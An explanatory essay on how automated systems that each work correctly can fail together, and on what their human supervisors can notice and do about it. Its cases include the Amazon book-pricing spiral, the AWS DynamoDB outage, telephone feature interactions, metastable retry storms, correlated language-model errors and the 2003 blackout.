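# Human oversight of interacting automated systems and the failures that arise only from their interaction

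## What a human supervisor of automated systems does, and what an interaction failure is

A human supervisor of automated systems watches machines do the work and steps in when something goes wrong. Air traffic controllers do this, as do the crews of nuclear power stations and the staff of firms whose software sets prices. One person often watches many systems, and those systems often affect one another. This can lead to an interaction failure, in which every machine works as designed but their combined behavior causes damage. Engineers and sociologists have studied how parts combine to cause accidents since 1979, when much of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A much smaller case from online bookselling shows the mechanism more clearly and involves only simple arithmetic.

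### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies from $1,730,045.91. Eisen at first thought the price of the new copies was a joke, but then he started reloading the page. He described what he saw in a blog post, which the AI Incident Database reprints as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

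Both sellers of new copies used software to set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, an increase of almost 27 per cent. After *n* rounds, a starting price of *p* became *p* × 1.268ⁿ. A $100 book reaches about $18.5 million after 51 rounds and passes $23 million on the 52nd, which at one round a day takes less than two months. Eisen's readings fit the formula. The price rose from $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, the increase that eight rounds would produce.

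The prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1, so neither seller could have worked out the direction from its own multiplier alone. If bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent to profnath's price instead of 27 per cent, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

Eisen could think of a plausible commercial reason for each pricing rule. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Bordeebook, he guessed, did not have it. It had far more customer ratings, so it could list a copy at a higher price, wait for a buyer who would pay more for a seller with a longer record, and then buy profnath's copy to fill the order. A markup of 27 per cent would cover that purchase. Neither program had an upper limit on the price it could set.

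On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's was soon $134.97, 1.270589 times as much. Someone had apparently intervened at profnath, while bordeebook's program kept running as before. A week later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a bigger seller was asking $197.67 for one in better condition.

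### Supervisory control

Each bookseller had given the routine work to a program and nominally kept the job of watching it. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which machines do the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (1984) described it as two loops in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. In the inner loop, a computer measures the process and corrects it without help. In the outer loop, a human supervisor plans the task, gives the computer its commands, monitors the execution, discovers when the computer has failed or finished, intervenes in emergencies, and learns from the experience.

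The outer loop does not need constant attention, which is much of its appeal. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, define supervisory control as a process in which a person interacts with the computer only "intermittently". One air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots fly them while the controller attends to routes and keeps the aircraft apart. Sheridan had already allowed for a single station that coordinates many automatic subsystems. In his description, though, the interaction is between the supervisor and each subsystem, whereas the trouble with the fly book arose between two subsystems with different owners.

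Most of Sheridan's functions are ordinary management. When something goes wrong, the supervisor's job narrows to five steps: noticing the problem, understanding its cause, deciding what to do, acting, and finishing all of this in time to prevent the harm. Sheridan's shorter statement, *Automation*, also separates monitoring from diagnosis and diagnosis from intervention. The distinction matters because a person can manage one and fail at the next. If a supervisor had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the five steps right, they would complete all five only about 59% of the time.

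The booksellers show how each step can go wrong when the fault lies between systems.

- **Notice.** The absurd price was on public display, but bordeebook had collected some 125,000 ratings in a year and presumably had a great many other listings. Nothing in its program treated a million-dollar paperback as an exception.
- **Understand.** An employee who opened the pricing log would have found a program applying its multiplier correctly. The explanation needed both sellers' prices side by side, over several days. Eisen had those, and even to him the numbers looked random on the first day.
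- **Decide.** The choices ran from correcting one listing to switching off automatic pricing altogether, and the second would have cost a large seller far more than one silly price.
- **Act.** Each seller could change only its own price or its own rule. Here that was enough, because a loop of two stops when either one drops out. Larger loops may be less obliging.
- **In time.** The sellers had weeks. Many supervisors have much less, and the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and serious harm, the time budget, may be shorter than any person's reaction.

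### Component failure and interaction failure

Whether either pricing program malfunctioned depends on the definition of malfunction. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook on safety engineering, uses a strict definition, under which a part fails only when it does not perform its intended function, as set by its specified requirements. A part that meets those requirements has not failed, even if the behaviour they require does harm in the larger system.

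In a component failure, at least one part does not do what its specification requires. In an interaction failure, every part meets its own specification, but the parts cause a failure by acting on one another. Leveson calls the resulting accidents "component failure accidents" and "component interaction accidents".

Leveson's leading example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed even though its legs and software both met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious electrical signals, as legs of that type normally do. The software engineers had been instructed to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so their program shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air.

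Leveson still identifies a mistake in the design of the whole system, because the designers had not worked out how leg deployment and engine control would affect each other. Mistakes of this type also differ from wear and tear. Engineers usually treat the failure of a valve as a random event, estimate how often it will happen, and fit a spare. The lander's flaw was there from the start, and a spare computer with the same software would have shut the engines down at the same moment.

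The supervisor is also a component, and can contribute to an interaction failure by doing exactly what the manual requires. Leveson points out that people sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that does not suit the circumstances, and sometimes contribute to accidents by following one. At Three Mile Island, the crew made matters worse by cutting back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, but by the definition above they did not fail, because their training required it.

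### Perrow's account and Leveson's

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents from the accident at Three Mile Island. His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, explains it in terms of two properties of systems.

One property is interactive complexity, which means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that the people in charge cannot readily see or understand. Feedback loops, shared connections and instruments that show the state of the plant only indirectly add to this complexity. The other property is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack to absorb it. The steps in a tightly coupled process come in a fixed order and cannot wait, and there is only one way to get the result. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary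 of Perrow's book, describes such a process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it starts.

A system can be tightly coupled without having complex interactions, and the reverse is also true. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways, so engineers can see what is happening when it fails, even if they cannot stop it. A university has many unplanned interactions but is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expects it to have what he calls system accidents. These are rare, but he calls them "normal" because he thinks they are inevitable in the long run. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, three of which had happened before. The crew could have handled any of the four alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but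 misleading.

Perrow also argues that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, while complex systems need local control, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both. The supervisor of many interacting systems is in the central position, seeing the whole system but little of the detail.

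Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single part. Reliability is a different property and can conflict with safety. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption for years while releasing poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. Her method therefore begins with constraints on the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her book, gives the example that the chemical methyl isocyanate must never touch water at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands. Designers then ask which combinations of correct behaviour could break the constraint.

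Perrow's and Leveson's accounts overlap a good deal, but they differ on what causes an accident. Perrow's system accidents start when small failures combine in an unexpected way, while Leveson's can happen without any failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) mentions this difference in a footnote, but it matters more than that placement suggests. In the case of the two booksellers, a search for small failures would have found none.

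They also disagree about how common these accidents are. Perrow thinks component failures are far more common, and he does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Challenger disaster as true system accidents because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Leveson says interaction accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex. Both could be right, since Perrow compares totals while Leveson describes a trend, but neither text gives a count.

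The strongest disagreement is over remedies. Dulac and colleagues call Perrow "overly pessimistic" and say that he reached his conclusion by considering only redundancy, whose drawbacks he described well. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens it by using separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, so that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. The criticism of the redundancy argument is fair, but it is a little unfair to Perrow, whose encyclopedia entry also uses air traffic control as an example of looser coupling. He does want society to abandon some systems, but he lists redesign with simpler interactions and looser coupling among the alternatives. It is still disputed how often designers can give up the efficiency that is usually the reason for tight coupling.

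### Where the boundary blurs

Perrow's list of things that can fail includes the design. On that reading, the missing price ceiling was a failure, and the fly book is a case of two faulty parts. The same events can be classified differently depending on the standard for "correct". If bordeebook's specification had included the line "never list a paperback above $1,000", its program would have violated the specification, and the same price spiral would count as a component failure.

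Whether a failure counts as an interaction failure also depends on what are listed as the system's parts, as Ladkin shows in a 1999 report on classifying the causes of aircraft accidents. He imagines two flight control computers on an Airbus A320, each waiting for a message from the other before it sends its own, so that both wait forever. He lists each computer as a part, and neither has failed, so he classes this as an interaction failure. A different list of parts could change that classification.

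Ladkin illustrates the point with an example from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Two boxes each output a zero if they receive a zero and otherwise do nothing. If each box's output is connected to the other's input, either a zero passes between them or both output nothing, and the boxes' specifications do not determine which. If the outputs are connected to each other, and the inputs to each other, the same boxes can only output nothing. Ladkin concludes that the connection is part of the system, and he argues that the specification is too. Anyone who accepts both additions can redescribe most interaction failures as the failure of a component, either the connection or the specification.

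This makes interaction failures hard to count, and it is one reason to distrust percentages. It matters less for using the distinction in practice. Ladkin's own test for a classification is whether different classes call for different precautions, and component and interaction failures do. Inspecting the parts one by one can find a component failure, but in an interaction failure every part will pass, however one labels the event afterwards. A sensible rule is to hold each part to the specification its makers had before the accident, since that was all the supervisor had to go on at the time.

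### AI agents

The newest systems to need supervisors are AI agents, which are language models that plan, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another make a multi-agent system. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company where one agent processes new employees and has to coordinate with others that set up computer access and payroll. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The two booksellers' programs, which did one multiplication each, were already a counterexample to such a guarantee.

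Agents make it harder to tell whether a system has followed its specification. A pricing rule is a number, and anyone can check whether the program applied it. An agent's instructions may be a few sentences of ordinary English, and the model works out the steps itself. Reid and colleagues say this adds flexibility but often makes the agent less predictable. When two agents together produce a bad result, their supervisor may be unable to tell whether either one departed from its instructions.

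## How parts that each work correctly produce a failing whole

The two booksellers' programs formed a feedback loop, one of several ways that correct parts can make a failing whole. Others are races, conflicting rules, overload that outlasts its cause, and similar systems that react to the same event in the same way. Failures often combine these. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 began with a race, and overload and feedback then extended it to more than 14 hours.

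### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a part's output passes through other parts and returns to it as input. The loop's gain, *g*, is the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. When the gain is above 1, a disturbance grows until it meets some limit. The booksellers' loop had a gain of about 1.268.

With a gain *g* below 1, the disturbance shrinks on each trip around the loop, but it can still do harm. If it starts at size *d* and the effects of successive trips add up, the total is *d* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …), or *d* / (1 − *g*). A gain of 0.5 doubles the original disturbance, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In principle this gives a supervisor some warning, because small disturbances have increasingly large effects as the gain approaches 1, but few supervisors can measure the gain. It is a property of the whole loop, which may run through something that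 nobody had listed as a part.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two components interacted through temperature. An air conditioner failed, a server's processor overheated, and a thermal manager put the server to sleep. The load balancer, a program that shares out work among servers, classed the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again, and the cycle repeated indefinitely. Someone watching either component alone would have seen it working correctly, with the thermal manager protecting a hot processor and the load balancer giving work to an idle machine. To see the loop, a person would have had to compare the two records and recognize that the added work was heating the processor.

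### Races

In a race, two processes each do something correct, but the result depends on which acts first. The failure often comes from a gap between a check and the action that relies on it. Suppose two bank clerks are serving the two holders of a joint account that contains $100. Before either clerk pays out, both check the balance and see that it covers an $80 withdrawal. Each then pays out $80. Both have obeyed the rule never to pay more than the balance, but the account is overdrawn by $60.

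The AWS outage had the same form. AWS rents out computing services, many of which depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. DynamoDB's machines change so often that only automation can keep its hundreds of thousands of DNS records current. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for where traffic should go, and programs called Enactors put the plans into effect. For resilience, AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate zones.

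Late on 19 October, Pacific time, this happened in the Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in force, which it was. The Enactor made this check only once, at the start.
2. It then ran into unusual delays as it worked through the list of endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach the service, and had to keep retrying.
3. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
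4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At about the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been right when it made it, but was now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. Every address for the regional endpoint disappeared, and the records were left in a state that stopped all the Enactors from applying another plan.

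If the delayed Enactor had reached that endpoint a little earlier, the second Enactor would have overwritten the old plan with the new one, and nobody would have noticed anything. The race was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which it did as a precaution against outages.

From 11:48 PM, programs could not connect to DynamoDB through the region's public endpoint. AWS's engineers started to investigate at once and had traced the failure to DNS by 12:38 AM. By 2:25 AM they had restored the records, which they had to do by hand because the automation could not repair its own state. The problem was easy to notice only after the damage was done. Before 11:48 the main visible sign was a slow Enactor, and the retry rule existed to deal with slowness.

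### Conflicting rules

Two rules can also conflict regardless of timing. Telephone engineers have long dealt with this because computer-controlled exchanges let them add optional features, such as call forwarding, to the basic service. Different developers usually write these features at different times and test each one alone. Engineers call it feature interaction when one feature changes what another does.

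*Feature Interaction*, a research review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), gives a case with three telephones. A uses call screening to block calls from A's telephone to C. B forwards calls to C whenever B's line is busy. If A calls B while B is busy, connecting the call to C breaks A's screening rule, but not connecting it breaks B's forwarding rule. Faster or more reliable equipment would make no difference, since no outcome satisfies both rules.

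*Secrets of Call Forwarding* (Zave, 1995) describes a parent who has blocked a number and a child who reaches it by calling a friend whose telephone forwards there. If the parent tested the block by dialling the number, the network would correctly refuse the call, but the child's call would look like an ordinary call to a friend.

A feature can also make another fail by changing the information it passes on. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example in which Carol has blocked all calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, who forwards his calls to Carol. The forwarding feature reasonably replaces Alice's number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that leg of the call, so the block misses the call and Carol's telephone rings. Even when a block works, voice mail can pick up the unanswered call and let the blocked caller leave a message.

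Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Zave mentions an exchange with twelve features, which make 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations of two or more. There are even more cases to test when the caller, the person called and the person who receives the forwarded call each have a different set of features. Calder and colleagues conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing is workable. Banning all interactions would not work either, because Zave insists that some are useful. For example, a physician who calls patients from home can use one feature to show a professional number instead of the home one. A patient who calls back then reaches another feature, which finds the physician wherever they are.

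### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some systems enter a bad state under temporary stress and stay there after the stress ends. Bronson and colleagues named such cases metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Computer engineers knew them too, under names like "retry storm" and "death spiral", but a common name made the cases easier to compare.

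Retries are the usual example. Farahbakhsh and colleagues model a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client program resends each unanswered request every four steps. Twenty overdue requests therefore produce 20 ÷ 4 = 5 retries per step, which use up the server's spare capacity. The tipping point, in overdue requests, is (capacity − load) × retry interval.

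With 12 overdue requests, 3 retries join the 30 new requests, and the server handles all 33 and starts to clear its backlog. Suppose a short surge in demand leaves 100 requests overdue. Then 25 retries join the 30 new requests, so 55 arrive at a server that can handle 35. The server handles requests in order of arrival, so it reaches every original before its retries, and all its work on retries is wasted. Of the 35 requests it handles per step, only about 35 × 30/55, or 19, are new. The other 11 new requests soon become overdue and add to the retries. The backlog keeps growing even though demand has returned to 30, which is below the server's capacity of 35.

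The server answers every request in turn, and the client keeps retrying each customer's request. A supervisor would see a server at full capacity and customers waiting, which looks like a simple shortage of servers.

A server with plenty of spare capacity can still get stuck after a temporary surge in requests. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. They raised the load to 15 for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server stayed stuck for the remaining half hour of the simulation when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35.

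The difference arises because the client is set to wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so each request times out before the server reaches it. One request can then become six, and a load of 5 requests a second can rise to 30, three times what the server can handle. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before the client times out. The longer queue was more dangerous, although it would turn fewer customers away in an ordinary busy spell.

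Operators often accept this vulnerability because it saves money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

Huang and colleagues also reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were of this type. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers directly reduced the load in over 55% of cases, for example by dropping requests. The reports were often vague, so classifying the failures took some judgement, and several cases are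 only plausibly metastable. Companies also tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the figures do not show how common such failures are.

In the AWS outage of October 2025, parts that each worked correctly kept the system failing after engineers had repaired DynamoDB. A separate AWS program manages the physical servers that the company rents out, and must renew its lease on each one every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the program tried to set up new leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

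The engineers had no established procedure for the problem. They tried several remedies before they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were in place by 5:28 AM, three hours after the original cause was gone.

The recovery then set off a feedback loop. Newly started servers were still waiting for their network settings, so automatic health checks failed even when the machines were healthy. The automation took those machines out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded and slowed the checking system, and the delays caused the automation to remove more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 AM by turning off automatic removal.

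Farahbakhsh and colleagues object to defining metastable failures by overload, because some of them look different. At a large gaming platform, a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Whenever a server missed its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were so busy that they missed their signals, and the manager put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so the replacements faced the whole load when they were ready and missed their signals as well. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed servers had recovered. The cause was not obvious from the code of the manager or the servers.

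### Similar systems that react alike

Backups and second opinions protect a system only if they do not fail together. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. If each checker has a chance *p* of missing an error and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For the same two checkers, a correlation of 0.5 raises that chance to 2.6%, or about once in 38.

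Systems can block each other simply by acting at the same time. In another of Zave's telephone examples, Alice and Bob each use a feature that waits until both their lines are free, calls its owner and then calls the other person. When the lines become free, both features dial at about the same moment. Neither can reach both people, so both wait briefly and try again, with the same result.

Electricity grids have had the same problem on a much larger scale. According to the American Public Power Association, a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in July 2024 led to the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand, which grid operators had not anticipated. The grid's own protection worked. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, warns in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that data centres can drop large amounts of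 demand even when the grid clears a fault normally.

Power Magazine explains how protective routines on a power line and in data centres combined. After a fault, protective equipment disconnects the line, then automatically reconnects it in case the fault has gone. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again. Equipment in the data centres counted these dips, typically switched to backup power after three within a minute, and stayed on backup until someone reconnected it to the grid by hand. Roughly 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. One data centre doing this would hardly have mattered to the grid. The settings belonged to the customers, so a grid supervisor would have seen only the voltage dips and then the missing demand.

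AI systems from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using models from several companies therefore gives less protection than one might expect, and may give even less as models improve.

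Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the 20% were no doubt poor candidates, since every employer was filling the same job. But no employer could have told from its own shortlist how many applicants had been rejected everywhere.

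How much of this agreement is excessive is harder to determine. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and unrelated people would also agree on them more often than chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with the baseline for independence. The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for explaining the overlap, but much less to a supervisor who counts on three models as three independent checks, because the models fail together whatever the reason.

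### Whether there is always a hidden faulty part

An engineer might object that all of these are design faults, since the Enactor should have repeated its check just before writing and the client should have waited longer between retries. AWS itself calls its race a "latent defect" and said that it would fix it before turning the automation back on. The chair of the operating committee at PJM, the grid operator, similarly called the data centres "too sensitive" after a later and larger loss of demand, and said that they were disconnecting too early.

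Designers can prevent many interaction failures, and someone can be responsible for a failure even when no part broke. Ordinary component failures also trigger many interaction failures. In the outages that Huang and colleagues studied, about 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or undetected bugs. Those outages involved both component and interaction failures, and removing the bug would not have ended them.

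The objection that one part must have been faulty is weaker when someone has to identify that part. The retry storm disappears if the client waits longer after each failed attempt, or if the server handles new requests before retries. In the AWS case, either a second check by the Enactor or a clean-up that refused to delete a plan in use would have prevented the outage. When a change to either of two parts would prevent a failure, calling one of them faulty is a decision about who should make the change. Farahbakhsh and colleagues hold that every failure stems from a fault, and they prove that in their model a metastable failure cannot happen without one. But the faults they define, which they call "sins of composition", are cycles in which each part's stabilising actions can disturb the next part.

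After a failure, people can nearly always identify a missing requirement, but it may be a new decision rather than something the designers forgot to write down. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. Should a call to Alice go on to Carol? Zave found excellent arguments on both sides of most such questions, and suspected that "there are no right answers to questions posed in this way". Her solution was to ask what the subscriber wanted. If Alice is away and Bob is her secretary, the call should go on to Carol, but if Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is away, it should stop at Bob's telephone.

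The standard features did not distinguish these situations, so Zave replaced three forwarding features with five. She would have screening block the child's call, because parents who distrust a number don't want their child to reach it by any route. She admits the answer could differ if the parents cared only about the telephone bill. Her rules are sensible, but the old features had not broken them, because nobody had yet made the distinctions they depend on.

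Finding the missing requirement before a failure is also much harder than naming it afterwards. In May 2025, Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom worked at AWS, described identifying systems vulnerable to metastable failure before they fail as an open problem. Their method starts with a quick mathematical model, checks its predictions in more realistic simulations, and ends with stress tests on the real service. At that point, five months before the lease program collapsed, they had simulated at most three dependent services together.

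There is some evidence that designers can make a system recover without finding the particular fault. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the gaming platform's cluster manager as if they did not know that busy servers missed their signals. The new manager delays each sleep command until the pending wake commands have had time to work. They proved that it recovers from any temporary wave of crashes, provided that the crashed servers eventually come back, the estimate of waking time is right, and servers stop missing signals as soon as enough of them are active.

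## What displays and alarms show while an interaction failure develops

When a system cannot recover by itself, a supervisor has to notice the failure, usually on screens that show one component at a time. An alarm sounds when a component's temperature, load or speed goes outside its limits. This works well for a worn pump or a dying battery, but it can fail when the problem comes from an interaction. Every component may stay within its limits, so that no alarm sounds, or one disturbance may push many connected components past their limits, so that hundreds of alarms sound at once.

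### Every part within its limits

A system of 100 components has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700 triples. At one second each, a supervisor would need 83 minutes to check every pair and 45 hours to check every triple. Most combinations do not matter, because most parts of a large system have little effect on one another, but a supervisor can safely skip a pair only after somebody has worked out that it is harmless. The load balancer and the thermal manager that kept overheating a server would have looked like a safe pair to skip.

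Electricity grids illustrate what is needed to monitor an interaction that engineers already understand. Suppose two power lines supply a city and each carries 60% of its safe maximum. Both are within their limits, but if either one fails, the other has to carry 120%. North American grid operators must therefore run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or generator, which is known as N-1 security.

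No meter on a power line measures the load it would carry if another line or a generator failed, so operators calculate it with two programs. A state estimator combines readings from across the grid into one consistent model. A contingency analysis then removes one line or generator at a time from the model and works out the load on the rest.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The failure began in northern Ohio, on lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy. According to the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the grid there was secure until 3:05 PM. Investigators simulated more than 800 possible equipment losses at that moment, and none would have overloaded a line or pushed voltages outside their limits.

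At 3:05 PM a major line touched an overgrown tree and shut down while carrying 44% of its rated load. The other lines took over its power and stayed within their normal ratings. But the grid was no longer secure, because losing one particular line would now push another past its emergency limit. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this. That particular line hit a tree after 26 minutes, at 88% of its rating, and a third line followed at 3:41 PM, at 93% of its emergency rating. FirstEnergy's instruments tracked the power on each line, but the company relied on twice-yearly flights to check the gap between wires and trees.

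FirstEnergy's operators did not know about these losses until about 3:45 PM. Their alarm software had stopped shortly after 2:14 PM, when it stalled on one alarm and new data piled up behind it. Alarm systems can be set up to report their own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to others, including the neighbouring utility AEP. The operators would have had to search many screens by hand to find a lost line in those readings, and they had no reason to do so.

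| Time | On the grid or in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 PM | The alarm software stops. | No more alarms arrive. |
| 2:27 PM | A line shared with AEP shuts down briefly and reconnects. | AEP calls to ask about it. The operators have no record of it. |
| 2:54 PM | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one. | The IT staff start work without telling the operators. |
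| 3:05 PM | The first major line fails. | Nobody notices. |
| 3:19 PM | An AEP technician has confirmed the 2:27 shutdown. | AEP calls again. An operator replies that they have had no alarms and see no problem. |
| 3:32 PM | The second line fails. | Power plants call about strange readings. The operators suspect a fault on someone else's system. |
| 3:41 PM | The line shared with AEP fails for good. | A minute later, an operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating. |
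| 4:06 PM | A fourth major line shuts down and the blackout spreads. | |

One operator's log has a 2:14 PM entry about the loss of alarms, but the operator may have written it later. The first clear sign that anyone in the control room knew about the loss came 88 minutes after the software stopped.

Until then, the operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the lines were working. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or silence instead of looking for information oneself. The silence could have meant either that the grid was healthy or that the alarm system had failed, and the operators never checked which. It even outweighed good evidence at AEP, which decided a minute after its second call to treat its own equipment's record of the shutdown as a "fluke".

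The IT staff had better information about the computers but still missed the fault. When they restarted the main server at 3:08 PM, its diagnostics showed that every expected program was running. The alarm program was running but frozen, and the staff did not ask the control room whether alarms had come back. A test alarm sent through the whole system would have exposed the problem.

FirstEnergy's operators had plenty of other clues. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called to say "I know something ain't right". A tree-trimming crew saw the second line touch a tree but named the wrong line, and FirstEnergy's operators could see that power was still flowing on the one the crew had named. The operators worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten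 logs and rarely passed on what callers had told them. They also had no wall map of the grid, which might have shown them where the lost lines were.

By 3:46 PM the only way left to prevent the blackout was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late.

This was only partly an interaction failure, because the alarm software broke down and the trees were too tall. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) goes further and attributes the blackout to the decisions of the people and organisations responsible, not to a failed alarm processor or a tree. FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees and tested its alarms, but working alarms would have shown the operators only that a line was out. They needed a contingency analysis to learn that the grid might not survive losing another. FirstEnergy had a program for this, which was probably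 running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it.

### Alarm floods

At Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the operators had far too many alarms. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant, and the staff spent about five hours trying to keep it running. One vessel's outlet valve had shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the vessel until it overflowed into the pipes that led to the flare. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

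*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the UK safety regulator HSE, lists an excessive number of alarms among the problems, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

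Floods like this come from connecting components that each have their own alarms. A disturbance that reaches 20 vessels, each with alarms for level, temperature and pressure, can set off 60 alarms from a single fault. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, describes the common mistake of giving the alarms for a cause and for its effects a similar priority. The original fault then looks much like its consequences in a long list.

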